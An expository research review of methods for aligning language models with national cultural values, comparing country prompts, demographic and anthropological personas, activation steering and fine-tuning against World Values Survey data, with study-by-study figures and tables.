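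They tried two search methods. COPRO repeatedly rewrites the best instruction found so far. MIPROv2 searches a wider range of instructions, can add worked examples, and uses a statistical model to select which combinations to try next. In each run, the researchers used 80% of the countries for the search and tested the resulting prompt on the other 20%. Over five runs, every country was in the test group once.

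MIPROv2 with a large proposer model gave the best results. It reduced Llama 4's average distance to 0.82, compared with 2.01 for the simple handwritten country prompt. The distance also fell from 2.01 to 1.50 for Gemma 3, from 1.69 to 1.37 for GPT-OSS 20B and from 1.78 to 1.36 for GPT-OSS 120B, but it rose from 0.97 to 1.35 for Llama 3.3. When a proposer with only 1 billion weights wrote the instructions, both methods left Gemma 3 further from its targets than the simple prompt had.

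With Llama 4, the handwritten prompt closed 29% of the distance, while a different instruction closed 71% with the same weights. One prompt's failure is therefore weak evidence of what a model has learned. If researchers had fine-tuned Llama 4 and compared the result only with the handwritten prompt, they could easily have credited the training with knowledge the model already had.

The optimised prompts depend partly on human survey data, since the search used it to choose among them. Each search produced one instruction for all countries, so the instruction can hardly contain the answers of countries left out of the search. It could contain a general correction, such as advice to give less liberal answers than the model otherwise would. The improvement carried over to new countries, but the search and the test used the same ten questions, so the experiment doesn't show whether it would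 carry over to new questions.

### Adding a respondent's age, class and education

A prompt that names only a country doesn't distinguish between the people who live there. Many researchers instead give the model a persona with the demographic details of a real survey respondent and ask it to answer as that person.

Liu and colleagues compared demographic personas with prompts that specified only a country, using seven small models and five countries: the United Kingdom, China, Germany, Mexico and Japan. On average, the personas produced answer distributions closer to the human ones in six of the seven models. The differences were mostly small. For Llama 3.1 8B, the Kullback-Leibler divergence was 0.601 with personas and 0.602 with only the country. The largest difference was for Qwen2.5 7B, at 0.482 with personas and 0.536 with only the country. Both kinds of prompt specify a culture, so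 these results don't show how far either one moved the models from their defaults.

Other tests have been less favourable to personas. *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues, 2026) used 31 questions and the American respondents from the World Values Survey. Llama-2-13B and Qwen3-4B answered each question with and without a persona, which listed up to eight of a respondent's attributes, such as age, income, religion and ethnic group. Over more than 70,000 pairs of respondents and questions, the personas produced no clear overall improvement in how well the models' answers matched the respondents', and often made the match significantly worse. The match hardly changed for most questions and worsened mainly for a few questions and for groups with few respondents.

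Since all the respondents were American, this experiment tested whether demographic detail helps a model tell Americans apart, so it doesn't contradict the finding that a country's name helps a model tell Jordan from Finland. The experiment suggests that a longer description of a person can be worse than none, at least in small models.

Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026), in *Whose Norms?*, studied social decisions instead of survey questions. In one of their scenarios, a visitor to a restaurant in the United States can tip the customary 15 to 20% or round up the bill. They asked 200 people in Brazil, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States what they would do in such situations and what would be socially appropriate. They then asked six models the same questions, with and without a persona giving a participant's country, age and gender.

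Each model's gap is the average difference between how often it chose the personal preference over the local custom and how often people did. With personas, the gap shrank from 0.278 to 0.217 for OLMo and from 0.188 to 0.146 for Qwen. It grew from 0.092 to 0.128 for DeepSeek, rose slightly for Llama and GPT, and barely changed for Mistral. The two models that improved had started with larger gaps than DeepSeek. As with Finland and GPT-4o, a prompt can worsen a match that was already good.

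### How anthropological prompting works

In *Investigating Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2024) tried to make better use of personas by asking the model to reason before it answers. They took the idea from ethnographic fieldwork, in which an anthropologist spends a long time with people to understand how they see things.

They matched each Egyptian respondent from the World Values Survey with an American respondent of the same sex, age, social class, education and marital status. This left 303 personas per country, and the two sets differed only in country of residence. They chose 30 questions about trust, politics, security, religion, migration and similar topics.

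An ordinary persona prompt in this study might describe a married man of 46 from Fayoum in Egypt, with higher education and from the lower middle class. It asks the model to answer from his perspective and to convince readers that he chose the answer. The anthropological version puts seven points before this description:

- People inside a group think about a question differently from outsiders. Anthropologists call these the emic and etic perspectives.
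- Answers depend on cultural context, including a person's origins, language, home and kin.
- Personal values and experience affect how people see daily life.
- Income, family wealth and class also matter.
- No culture is better than another.
- Age and place are important.
- People may respond to the exact phrasing of a question.

After the persona, the model must write one paragraph of reasoning based on these seven points, then give the number of its chosen answer on a new line. The points contain no facts about Egypt, so any Egyptian content in the reasoning has to come from the model.

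AlKhamissi and colleagues scored the answers against those of the actual respondents in two ways. The hard score is the share of exact matches. The soft score gives partial credit on ordered scales: if a person chose option y, the model chose ŷ and there are N options, the model gets

1 − |ŷ − y| / (N − 1)

On a four-option question, an answer one step away from the person's scores 0.67. The researchers left out cases where the matched Egyptian and American had given the same answer, because such cases can't show whether a model distinguishes the two cultures.

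The anthropological prompt was tested on GPT-3.5, in English, for the Egyptian personas only. The model answered each question once with this prompt, but five times with the ordinary prompt, where the most common answer was counted.

| Prompt | Soft score | Hard score |
|---|---|---|
| Persona, majority of five answers | 48.3% | 24.4% |
| Persona and anthropological reasoning, one answer | 51.0% | 28.4% |

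AlKhamissi and colleagues regarded the majority vote as an advantage for the ordinary prompt, which makes the improvement more impressive. It also matters that both scores rose, because a model can raise its soft score just by choosing answers in the middle of the scale, which are never very wrong, but this would not necessarily produce more exact matches.

The gain is only 2.7 points on one score and 4.0 on the other, and both scores remain low. Random guessing on four-option questions would match a quarter of the answers. With just 30 questions, large changes on a few could account for much of the gain.

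The experiment can't show whether the anthropology was responsible, because the new prompt added both the seven points and a paragraph of reasoning. To separate the two, the researchers could have asked the model to reason about the persona without the seven points, or given it the points and asked for an immediate answer. Every prompt also included an Egyptian persona, so the results concern only prompted answers.

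AlKhamissi and colleagues were particularly interested in people whose views are rare online. Averaged over four models, both languages and both countries, ordinary persona prompts matched the answers of higher-class and better-educated respondents more closely. With anthropological prompting, GPT-3.5's scores for Egyptians rose among the underrepresented groups and became more even across classes and education levels. But only 7 of the 303 personas had a lower level of education and only 25 belonged to the lower class, so the result for education in particular needs a larger sample.

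### Later tests of anthropological prompting

Liu and colleagues tried the method again on three models, with the same five countries as before and 44 questions on social values and norms. The table gives the share of individual answers that matched, followed by the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the human distribution (lower is better).

| Model | Demographic persona | Country name only | Anthropological prompt |
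|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.6% / 0.601 | 32.7% / 0.602 | 30.4% / 0.569 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 44.1% / 0.482 | 39.2% / 0.536 | 34.2% / 0.556 |
| Mistral 7B | 32.7% / 0.608 | 31.0% / 0.623 | 22.6% / 0.660 |

The anthropological prompt produced the lowest share of matching answers in all three models. For Mistral and Qwen, the share was about ten points lower than with the ordinary persona. Only Llama's divergence improved: the overall mix of its answers moved closer to the population's, although fewer answers matched those of the individual being simulated.

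The anthropological prompt has the model write a paragraph before every answer, which takes time, so Liu and colleagues limited this test to six hours per country and 50 personas, compared with 1,000 for the other prompts. The smaller sample raises the measured divergence. With natural logarithms, chance variation among n answers adds roughly (K − 1)/(2n), where K is the number of options the model uses. For four options, this is 0.03 with 50 personas and 0.0015 with 1,000. That could explain a good part of the deterioration for Qwen and Mistral, and it makes Llama's improvement more notable. The smaller sample does not bias the share of matching answers in this way, and because 50 personas in five countries produce 11,000 answers, drops of ten points are too large to be due to chance alone.

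The models, countries and questions all differed from the original, so this was not a strict replication. GPT-3.5 was also much larger, and small models may write poor reasoning about a culture and then follow it. Still, Liu and colleagues' results are a good reason not to treat anthropological prompting as a general improvement on personas. In their study, the prompts also generally did worse than fine-tuning.

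Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap in Cultural Alignment*, proposed a new way to train models for particular cultures and compared it on practical tasks with baselines that included anthropological prompting. They reported F1 scores, which combine the share of true cases a model finds with the share of its positive answers that are correct. A perfect score is 100.

| Task | Original model | Anthropological prompt |
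|---|---|---|
| Offensive language, Arabic | 38.7 | 76.2 |
| Abusive language, Turkish | 50.5 | 69.2 |
| Racism, Bengali | 50.7 | 49.4 |
| Gender bias, Chinese | 16.7 | 0.0 |
| Cultural knowledge, Korea | 38.3 | 40.0 |
| Cultural knowledge, China | 36.1 | 25.0 |
| Cultural knowledge, Turkey | 47.8 | 27.8 |

The prompt did better than all the trained models in the comparison on Arabic offensive language, but the model didn't correctly identify any cases of Chinese gender bias. The prompt also lowered the scores for Germany and Spain on the knowledge test, so scores fell for four of the five countries in that test.

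The knowledge questions went to Qwen2.5 7B and the other tasks to Llama 3.1 8B, so we can't tell how much of the contrast comes from the task and how much from the model. The instruction for the Llama tasks also asked for only a 0 or 1, with no reasoning. If it applied to the anthropological prompt too, the model may never have written the paragraph that was supposed to help. None of these tasks measures values, since a model can recognise a Turkish insult without matching people's views on divorce.

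### Prompts that contain local answers

All the prompts so far rely on what the model has already learned about a country or a kind of person. A researcher can also put a few local survey answers into the prompt as examples before the question. This is a form of in-context learning, in which a model picks up a pattern from its input while its weights stay the same. Zhang and colleagues cite Choenni and Shutova (2024) for this approach.

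Examples can give a model more information than a country's name. A name conveys less than 8 bits, while ten examples convey up to 20 bits if each gives the most common of four answers, and up to about 174 if each gives the percentages for every option. If the examples showed strong disapproval of divorce, even a model that knew nothing about Thailand could guess that the population also disapproves of abortion.

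The value personas of Abels and colleagues also contain local answers, but as descriptions. A language model turned each possible answer to the cultural map's ten questions into a sentence beginning with "You", and each persona consisted of the ten sentences that matched a real respondent's answers. The model under test then answered other questions as that person. Abels and colleagues repeated this for many respondents from a country and averaged the answer probabilities to predict the answers of the country as a whole.

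The test covered a dozen models, including versions of GPT 5.4, Gemini 3 and Qwen 3.5, and used 35 questions that were not used to build the personas. It compared ten countries: the United Kingdom and nine at the edges of the cultural map, such as Ghana, Japan and Sweden. Value personas predicted the average answers better than country prompts or demographic personas for most combinations of model and country. The largest improvements were for countries that models usually represent badly, such as Ghana.

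A model can easily assume that someone who disapproves of homosexuality is conservative in general, though that person may hold liberal views on other subjects. Abels and colleagues therefore asked for sentences that discouraged such conclusions, and the predictions got worse without this precaution.

They also gave the models the same kind of information as plain examples, listing the respondent's survey answers directly. This worked substantially less well than the descriptions. Adding the respondent's nationality helped a great deal with the plain examples but only a little with the descriptions. The models evidently made better use of the local information when it came as a description of a person. A weak result from in-context examples may therefore be due to how the answers were presented, and doesn't prove that the answers were uninformative.

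The survey supplied the information about Ghana behind the Ghanaian results. Each persona contained ten answers from a real Ghanaian, and the country's average came from many such people. The models had to relate those answers to opinions on other subjects, presumably using associations learned in training. The results therefore don't show that the models already contained accurate information about Ghanaian values and only needed a better prompt to produce it.

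Examples can also work as a country's name does, by pointing the model to a culture it already knows. A study could test this by naming the country in every prompt and comparing prompts with no examples, with real local answers, and with answers from another country. If the model already knows the country well, the real answers should add little to the name. If they improve its answers to new questions and the foreign ones don't, the model is using local information that it did not use when given only the name. Fine-tuning on survey data also supplies such information, so it is fairer to compare it with a prompt containing the same data than with one that gives only the country's name.

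## How far does activation steering move a model's cultural values?

In the most direct test so far, steering combined with a detailed country prompt reduced three small models' average distance from four countries on the cultural map by 26% to 84%. Naming the country without steering hardly helped. But the researchers set the strength of steering using each country's survey results, and pushing a model along one axis of the map also moved it along the other. There is less evidence about steering without a country prompt. In a test of moral preferences, steering alone improved the match with human answers by only about 5%.

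### Building a steering vector

A steering vector is computed from pairs of texts that differ in one respect. Veselovsky and colleagues used prompts with and without a country's name. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (Dang, Kieu and Masud, 2026) uses the two possible answers to a dilemma, such as whether a company should replace religious holidays with elective ones. The researchers ran the model on each dilemma twice, once with the secular answer appended and once with the traditional answer. The vector is again the average difference between the two sets of activations, secular minus traditional.

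Both texts in a pair describe the same company and holidays, so most of that content cancels out, leaving whatever consistently distinguishes secular answers from traditional ones. None of the pairs mentions a country, so this vector contains no information about Denmark or India. Researchers can also build vectors for single values. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) distinguishes vectors for a model's intrinsic values from vectors for prompted ones.

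Suppose an activation had only two numbers, and the averages were (2.0, 0.5) for secular answers and (1.2, 0.9) for traditional ones. The steering vector would be their difference, (0.8, −0.4). With a strength α of 0.5, steering would change an activation of (1.0, 1.0) to (1.4, 0.8). A strength of −0.5 would change the original activation to (0.6, 1.2), moving it in the traditional direction. The arithmetic is the same for real activations, which have thousands of numbers.

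The researcher still has to choose which layers to steer and how strongly. Dang and colleagues tried each layer in turn and kept the four where steering changed the answers most. In a small Llama model with 28 layers, for example, these were layers 8, 9, 11 and 12. Above a strength of about 0.5 or 0.6, the models hardly moved any further on the map, but their text became less fluent.

Steering too strongly can also weaken the behaviour it is meant to produce. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours, from personality traits such as extraversion to talking like a pirate, at strengths from 1 to 20. As the strength rose, the behaviour usually became more pronounced and then less so, while the coherence and relevance of the answers fell throughout. The later layers were presumably receiving activations unlike any they had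 processed in training. Vectors made from more examples could be used at higher strengths. The strengths in different studies aren't comparable, because each one multiplies a vector of a different length.

### Steering on the cultural map

Dang and colleagues used dilemmas partly because direct survey questions worked badly. Llama refused to answer 10% of these questions when the prompt named a country and 30% when it gave a detailed profile. Qwen gave a 5 or 6 out of 10, the middle of the scale, in 40% of its answers. The researchers had a language model write dilemmas about family life, work and the law, based on the cultural map's ten questions. They kept 600, and used half to build the vectors and half for testing.

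For each test dilemma, they compared the scores z that the model gave to the two answer letters:

P = e^(z⁺) / (e^(z⁺) + e^(z⁻))

The researchers converted P, the probability of the secular or self-expressive answer, to the scale of the original survey question and calculated the model's position on the map from the averages.

The experiments used models of 3 to 4 billion weights and covered Denmark, India, Mexico and Vietnam. One prompt only named the country. A longer one described a person with a typical local name and gave them answers to all ten map questions, based on the country's averages. The Vietnamese profile, for example, described someone called Minh who is careful in dealing with people and would never sign a petition. The table gives the average distance from the four countries' survey positions.

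| Model | No country named | Country named | Detailed profile | Profile and steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 3.19 | 3.04 | 1.99 | 1.41 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2.15 | 2.24 | 2.04 | 1.59 |
| Qwen3 4B | 3.11 | 2.98 | 2.70 | 0.50 |

Only the first column shows a default. Naming the country produced a statistically significant improvement in 1 of 12 combinations of model and country, and the profile did so in 5. The researchers also tried steering with the profile in the prompt, using either the vector described above or one built while the profile was in the prompt. Across both versions, steering gave significant improvements in 22 of 24 cases, and both exceptions were for Gemma on Denmark.

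With Vietnam, the profile alone reduced Qwen's distance only from 2.97 to 2.87, although it practically listed the answers. Adding the vector reduced it to 0.30. Llama moved much less. Some models may respond poorly to such prompts. *Steering LLMs Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30* (2026) found that personas reliably changed some models' moral answers and had no effect on others.

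Steering sometimes moved the model further from the target country. With the profile alone, Gemma was 1.18 from Vietnam and 1.19 from Denmark. Adding the vector increased these distances to 1.67 and 1.63. This is odd, because the researchers could have chosen a strength of zero. They picked the strength using 120 separate dilemmas, and it evidently didn't always suit the test dilemmas.

They chose each strength by minimising the distance to the target country's survey position. The vector only points towards secular or self-expressive values, and Vietnam's survey results determined how far to push Qwen. It is therefore unfair to compare steering with a prompt that just names the country, since nobody adjusted that prompt to fit Vietnam. Eren and colleagues also used survey results to search for prompts, but they tested the prompts on countries left out of the search. A similar test of steering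 would require predicting the right strength for a country without using its survey results.

The dilemmas are also an imperfect substitute for the survey. Dang and colleagues gave both to 65 Vietnamese people. Survey answers were significantly related to choices in the matching dilemmas for six of the ten questions, and for trust the correlation was negative. The human positions on the map come from survey answers, while the models' positions come from dilemmas. Real Vietnamese people might therefore also appear some way from Vietnam on the map if placed by their dilemma choices.

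Dang and colleagues report that combining steering with a country prompt brought all three models closer to the human positions than steering alone did. This fits the Bayesian account, in which prompts and steering both add to a persona's odds. Steering without a country prompt certainly moved the models' defaults, and a negative strength moved them the other way. It is less clear how close steering alone brought those defaults to the four countries, because Dang and colleagues don't give country-by-country distances for it.

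Steering also made the models less accurate on 1,000 general knowledge and reasoning questions. Gemma's accuracy fell from 60.8% to 56.4% with the vector and to 53.6% with the vector and profile together. The profile alone reduced it to 56.2%, so the vector was not the only cause. With the vector, Qwen's accuracy fell by about three percentage points and Llama's by about two.

### Moving one axis also moves the other

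Ideally, a vector for secular values would move a model along the traditional-secular axis and leave its position on the survival-self-expression axis unchanged. Dang and colleagues measured how far this was from happening with an entanglement ratio:

E = |movement on the other axis| / |movement on the intended axis|

The ratio is 0 if only the intended axis changes and 1 if both axes change equally. With steering alone, it was 0.72 for Llama, 0.77 for Gemma and 0.81 for Qwen. Adding the country profile reduced it to 0.53, 0.73 and 0.74 respectively. So a vector that moved Gemma two units towards secular values would typically also move it about one and a half units on the other axis.

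This matters for countries that differ from the default in only one respect. If one vector moves a model by (1, 0.77) and the other by (0.77, 1), moving it by (1, 0) requires applying the first at 2.46 times its original strength and subtracting 1.89 times the second. The models stopped responding to stronger steering fairly early, so strengths this high might not have the calculated effect.

Dang and colleagues see a parallel with people, since countries' positions on the two axes have a correlation of 0.474. A model trained on human writing could well have learned that secular societies also tend to value self-expression. But the correlation and the ratio measure different things. If countries varied equally on both axes, a country one unit more secular than another would on average be about 0.47 units further towards self-expression, less than the 0.72 to 0.81 found in the models. The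 ratio also doesn't measure direction, so a high value doesn't mean that positions on the two axes moved together as they do among countries. Some of the entanglement may come from how the map is calculated, because both coordinates use all ten answers.

Gemma's results for Denmark are an example of entanglement. Steering with the profile moved the model towards Denmark on the traditional-secular axis but away from it on the survival versus self-expression axis. The effect of steering also depended on the setting. The self-expression vector moved Qwen 0.15 units towards self-expression in workplace dilemmas but 0.22 units towards survival in legal ones. Qwen's overall position hardly changed, so someone looking only at that would have concluded that the vector had no effect.

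### A fixed vector compared with a panel of personas

*Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (Dao-Sy, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) proposes DISCA, a method that adjusts a model's answers without training it or changing its activations. DISCA puts each question to the model under four personas based on World Values Survey data for the target country: a young person, a middle-aged person, an older person and a national average. It averages how strongly the personas favour each answer, then makes a small further correction, which it keeps only if two separate calculations agree. Finally, it pulls the result towards the average of its earlier decisions for that country.

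They tested it mainly on car-crash dilemmas, in which the model chooses which of two groups to spare. The dilemmas vary the groups' species, sex, age, fitness, social status and size. This gives six preferences per country, which the researchers compared with millions of human judgements. These are moral preferences about an unusual situation, so we can learn little from them about religious or family values.

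The table shows the distance between Phi-4's six preferences and the human ones, averaged over 20 countries. Phi-4 has 14 billion parameters, and the dilemmas were in each country's language.

| Method | Distance |
|---|---|
| Original model | 0.454 |
| Prompt describing the country's values | 0.452 |
| Steering vector | 0.430 |
| Random changes inside the model, averaged | 0.403 |
| Average of six personas | 0.364 |
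| DISCA | 0.346 |

Dao-Sy and colleagues built the steering vector by contrasting prompts asking for someone from the country who held a typical local value with prompts asking for someone with the opposite values. Adding the vector at one layer with a fixed strength reduced the distance by 5%, compared with 24% for DISCA. They suggest that one fixed direction was a poor match for six separate preferences. If a country's people care more than the model about sparing the young and less about sparing the fit, a vector that strengthens both preferences will fix one and worsen the other. DISCA can give a different correction for each dilemma. The researchers also concede that more layers or better prompts might have improved the vector.

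Another explanation, that the model became less certain, seems at least as important. The fourth row of the table shows the result of switching off random parts of the network and averaging eight runs. This adds no information about any country, but it beat the steering vector, probably by making the model less certain. If people in a country spare the younger group 65% of the time and the model does so 95% of the time, anything that pulls the model towards 50% reduces the distance until the model reaches 65%. Averaging several personas can have the same effect.

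When Dao-Sy and colleagues gave DISCA the profile of the most different country instead of the right one, the distance rose only from 0.356 to 0.359 for Qwen2.5-7B, and from 0.395 to 0.416 for the 14-billion-parameter version. The methods that beat the fixed vector may therefore have won largely by giving less extreme answers, so the vector's poor result is weak evidence that steering can't convey a country's values.

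### Steering cultural content

Researchers have also used steering to make text more local. This tests cultural content rather than values, since a story can mention olive oil and Greek Easter without taking a position on divorce.

Veselovsky and colleagues tested whether Gemma 2 9B chose the answer that fitted the local culture. They asked it about likely names and cities, and used two sets of questions on customs and other cultural facts. The table compares the results for prompts that didn't name a country, the same prompts with steering, and prompts that named the country.

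| Questions | No country named | With steering | Country named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 42.6% | 79.7% | 100% |
| Names | 60.7% | 73.7% | 90.9% |
| Culture, written by a model | 55.7% | 60.6% | 78.6% |
| Culture, from an existing test | 75.2% | 76.9% | 86.0% |

On the task about cities, steering achieved 65% of the improvement that came from naming the country, but on the existing culture test it achieved only 16%. Steering seems to have been better at indicating which country was relevant than at bringing out detailed knowledge. A vector built from questions about names also worked on the other tasks. The average of other cultures' vectors helped too. One of the two options in these tests was always American, so this average might only have steered the model away from American answers, but the improvement was similar when the options came from several cultures.

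Steering did have an advantage in short stories. Naming the country in the prompt made the stories more alike and more stereotypical. Steered stories were almost as varied as those written without a country prompt, and a language model rated them less stereotypical and more faithful to the culture than the prompted ones.

Khanuja, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation*, built vectors from more specific features. They used sparse autoencoders, which are additional networks that break an activation down into many features, with only a few active at a time. Many of these features have a recognisable meaning, such as tea or olive oil. They ran a model on about 4,300 statements about 22 countries and selected the features that were most informative about which country a statement was about. For each country, they averaged these features, subtracted the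 average for the other countries, and converted the difference back into a vector for the model's activations.

Two language models then compared stories for cultural faithfulness. When Gemma 2 9B wrote the stories, they rated the steered story higher than one from a prompt saying "I am from" the country in 48% of comparisons, and lower in 24%, with the rest tied. Combining steering with the prompt beat the prompt alone in 55% of comparisons. But for each country, the researchers had chosen the weakest steering that scored higher than the prompt and kept the text reasonably fluent. If they made that choice using the same stories that were later compared, the comparison was biased towards steering.

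For Egypt, steering alone won 5 comparisons and lost 11, while steering with the country named won 13 and lost 5. The vector may have contained useful information about Egypt without making clear enough which country the story was about.

### Steering, prompting and fine-tuning outside culture

Bas and Novak's tests of 50 behaviours help explain why steering works better for some purposes than others. For personality traits, steering scored 90.8 out of 100 and a prompt scored 87.9 on the same model. For imitating public figures such as Marie Curie, steering scored 51.4 and the prompt scored 89.1. They conclude that steering can change a model's dispositions but can't supply the knowledge needed to imitate a particular person.

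National values seem to involve both disposition and knowledge. A single vector can plausibly change a model's disposition by making it more traditional. Answering as Vietnamese people do also requires knowledge of how traditional they are on each subject. In Dang and colleagues' experiment, that knowledge came from the profile and from the survey results used to set the steering strength.

In Bas and Novak's experiments, the model's answers had an average coherence score of 49.3 with steering, compared with about 88 with prompts. The steering average appears to include steering that was much too strong, so it exaggerates the loss of coherence at a well-chosen strength. Bas and Novak also list fine-tuning of the same Llama model in their methods section, but they report results only for steering and prompting.

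Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, looked at why ordinary vectors often do worse than prompts. They took answers a model had written under an instruction, and compared its activations on the same text with and without the instruction. The difference was large at some tokens and close to zero at others, whereas an ordinary vector pushes equally hard everywhere. They therefore trained a steering method that calculates a separate strength for each token from its activation h:

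strength = max(0, w·h + b)

The new method learns w and b so that the steered activations, or the resulting text, resemble those the prompt produces. In tests of three personality traits on Llama 3.1 8B, with coherence held at the prompt's level, an ordinary vector at one layer scored 30.2, the prompt scored 95.7, and the new method, applied at every layer, scored 96.4. A trained vector applied at every layer with the same strength for all tokens scored 91.3, so much of the improvement over the ordinary vector came from better training and using more layers.

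They also compared all three approaches on the same two models, using 500 concepts that the models were supposed to work into their answers. The scores run from 0 to 2 and combine whether the concept appears with how fluent and relevant the answer is. Most of the results for the older methods came from earlier publications that used the same test.

| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
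| Ordinary steering vector | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 0.641 | 0.602 |
| Best LoRA variant | 0.793 | 0.631 |
| Prompt | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| Steering trained to imitate a prompt | 0.871 | 1.120 |

The ordinary steering vector did far worse than both the prompt and fine-tuning. Fine-tuning was competitive with the prompt on the small model but did much worse on the larger one, although there were only 72 training examples per concept. These results may not carry over to survey questions. If a survey measures only the probabilities of A and B, steering has to shift the model correctly at just one token, so uneven strength across a long answer matters less.

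Steering that imitates a prompt also depends on having a good prompt. Naming Finland moved GPT-4o away from Finnish values, and a vector trained to imitate such a prompt would probably do the same. *VISTA* (2026) instead estimates a person's values from a few survey answers, then uses a second network to turn the estimate into a change inside Llama 3 8B without altering the model's weights. On the World Values Survey and two other datasets, this method matched or beat a prompt containing the same answers. This is a fairer test than comparing steering with a prompt that only names a country, because both methods had the same information. The prompt's wording could still matter, since Abels and colleagues found that models made better use of survey answers when they were rewritten as a description of a person.

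## On the same model and survey, how much does fine-tuning add to a prompt?

If a prompt already names the country, fine-tuning a small model on its own answers adds at most about 1.8 points out of 100, and a better prompt can add nearly as much. Training on real survey results added three to five points in a comparison of many methods, and considerably more in a second study that used a different score. Much of this larger gain depends little on naming the right country, though. In the second study, about three quarters of the improvement remained when the researchers named a random one.

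The evidence comes from four studies that each tested prompts and fine-tuning on the same models, with the same questions and score. In all four, the prompts used to test the trained models named the country, so the results describe prompted answers and not the models' default answers.

### Four matched comparisons

In *Self-Pluralising Culture Alignment for Large Language Models*, Xu, Leng and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3 8B on answers the model itself had given when told to be from a particular culture, a method they call CultureSPA. They tested it on 260 World Values Survey questions in 18 countries. The same questions had served as examples for writing the training questions, but the training data included no answers from real people.

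*ACE-Align* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared two prompts and eight kinds of training on Llama 3.1 8B in 14 countries. Most of the training used the World Values Survey. The test questions for 11 countries came from a different survey, the International Social Survey Programme. That survey had no comparable data for Egypt, Ethiopia and Nigeria, so the researchers tested these countries on a fifth of the World Values Survey data, which they had kept out of training.

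Liu and colleagues trained their seven models on simulated conversations, without any survey answers, and tested them on 44 World Values Survey questions.

In *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained seven models on the results of 150 World Values Survey questions in 46 countries. They kept 17 other countries and about 60 questions on politics for testing.

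The table's first row comes from Xu and colleagues, the next five from Luo and colleagues, the two divergences from Liu and colleagues, and the last two rows from Cao and colleagues. Higher is better except for the divergences.

| Model | Training data | Score | Plain prompt | Other prompt | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Its own answers | 0 to 100 | 66.22 | 67.50 | 67.29 |
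| Llama 3.1 8B | Its own answers | 0 to 100 | 81.25 | 81.64 | 81.61 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Survey distributions | 0 to 100 | 81.25 | 81.64 | 84.49 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Survey answers and group differences | 0 to 100 | 81.25 | 81.64 | 85.87 |
| Qwen3 8B | Its own answers | 0 to 100 | 78.33 | 73.63 | 76.56 |
| Qwen3 8B | Survey answers and group differences | 0 to 100 | 78.33 | 73.63 | 83.54 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Simulated conversations | Divergence | 0.601 | 0.569 | 0.511 |
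| Qwen2.5 7B | Simulated conversations | Divergence | 0.482 | 0.536 | 0.488 |
| Llama 3 8B, new questions | Survey distributions | 0 to 1 | 0.59 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3 8B, trained questions in new countries | Survey distributions | 0 to 1 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.89 |

The plain prompt contains the name of a country or culture and, in Luo's and Liu's studies, a description of a respondent. The other prompt differs between studies. In the first row, it is an instruction to think about related cultures. In the next five rows, and for Llama in Liu's study, it is anthropological prompting. For Qwen2.5, it contains only the country name. In the last two rows, it is an instruction to write out the percentage for each answer.

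The first row uses a different scoring formula from the next five, so 67 and 81 aren't comparable. Within each row, the model, questions and score are the same. Training on a model's own answers did about as well as the other prompt on both Llama models, and worse than the plain prompt on Qwen3. Training on conversations helped one model but not the other. Training on survey distributions beat every prompt in the table.

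Luo and colleagues use Santurkar and colleagues' alignment score, 1 − W/(N − 1), multiplied by 100. N is the number of answer options, and W is how many steps along the scale the model's answers would have to move, on average, to match the human distribution. If every question had four options, the plain prompt's score of 81.25 would mean an average move of 0.56 steps. Training the model on its own answers would leave this at 0.55. Training on survey distributions would reduce it to 0.47, and the best method would reduce it to 0.42, which is still about three quarters of the plain prompt's distance.

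### Training a model on its own answers

CultureSPA begins with the 260 survey questions. Llama 3 wrote about 13,000 new questions on the same 13 topics, using five existing questions as examples each time. It then answered each new question 19 times, once as a person with its "own set of values" and once as a person from each of the 18 cultures.

Xu and colleagues kept a prompted answer only if it differed from the one the model gave when no culture was named. For example, if the model calls religion "rather important" when no culture is named but "very important" when told that it has a Thai background, the question goes into the training data with the answer "very important". About 27% of the prompted answers passed this filter, which left 62,127 training examples. Naming a culture often changed the answers to questions about religion, security, corruption and the economy, but naming the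 United States changed very little. The prompts used in training also named the culture.

Xu and colleagues improved the match across cultures most when they trained on the changed answers. Training on a random sample of answers also improved it across cultures, but by less. Training on as many unchanged answers as changed ones improved the match for a few countries, such as Canada and Australia, but made it much worse for Asian and African countries.

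They conclude that an answer is more likely to be accurate if it changes with the culture, and more likely to reflect the model's bias if it doesn't. A simpler possible explanation is that training teaches the model to react more strongly to the culture's name, because the name always changes the answer in the filtered data. That would help a model that had been reacting too weakly, even if many of the training answers were wrong. After training, the model's answers did separate Western countries more clearly from the others, as the survey data do.

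With the plain prompt, fine-tuning raised the average score from 66.22 to 67.29. The score is 100 minus the distance between the model's answers and each country's most common answers, measured as a percentage of the largest possible distance. It rose for 14 of the 18 countries, including Kenya and Bolivia, but fell by 1.5 points for Ethiopia.

Without fine-tuning, the model scored 67.50 when prompted to think first about three similar cultures and three different ones. Fine-tuning added only 0.27 with that prompt. The lists of cultures may have given the model outside information. For example, the cultures listed as similar to Bolivia's were those of Zimbabwe, India and Ukraine, which the model was unlikely to guess from the country's name.

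Xu and colleagues also used the longer prompt to generate a second set of training data. A model trained on these answers scored 68.01 with the plain prompt, higher than the original model scored with the longer prompt. Training can apparently build the benefit of a long prompt into the weights, so a short prompt is enough afterwards.

Fine-tuning can't add facts about Thai opinion here, because the model wrote every training answer. If the model wrongly expresses approval of something whenever it is told to be Thai, training will reinforce the mistake. Training can make the model use its existing knowledge more consistently. It could also change the model's default answers if the developer removed the culture's name from the training prompts, since the model would then learn to give Thai answers without being told to, but Xu and colleagues kept the name in.

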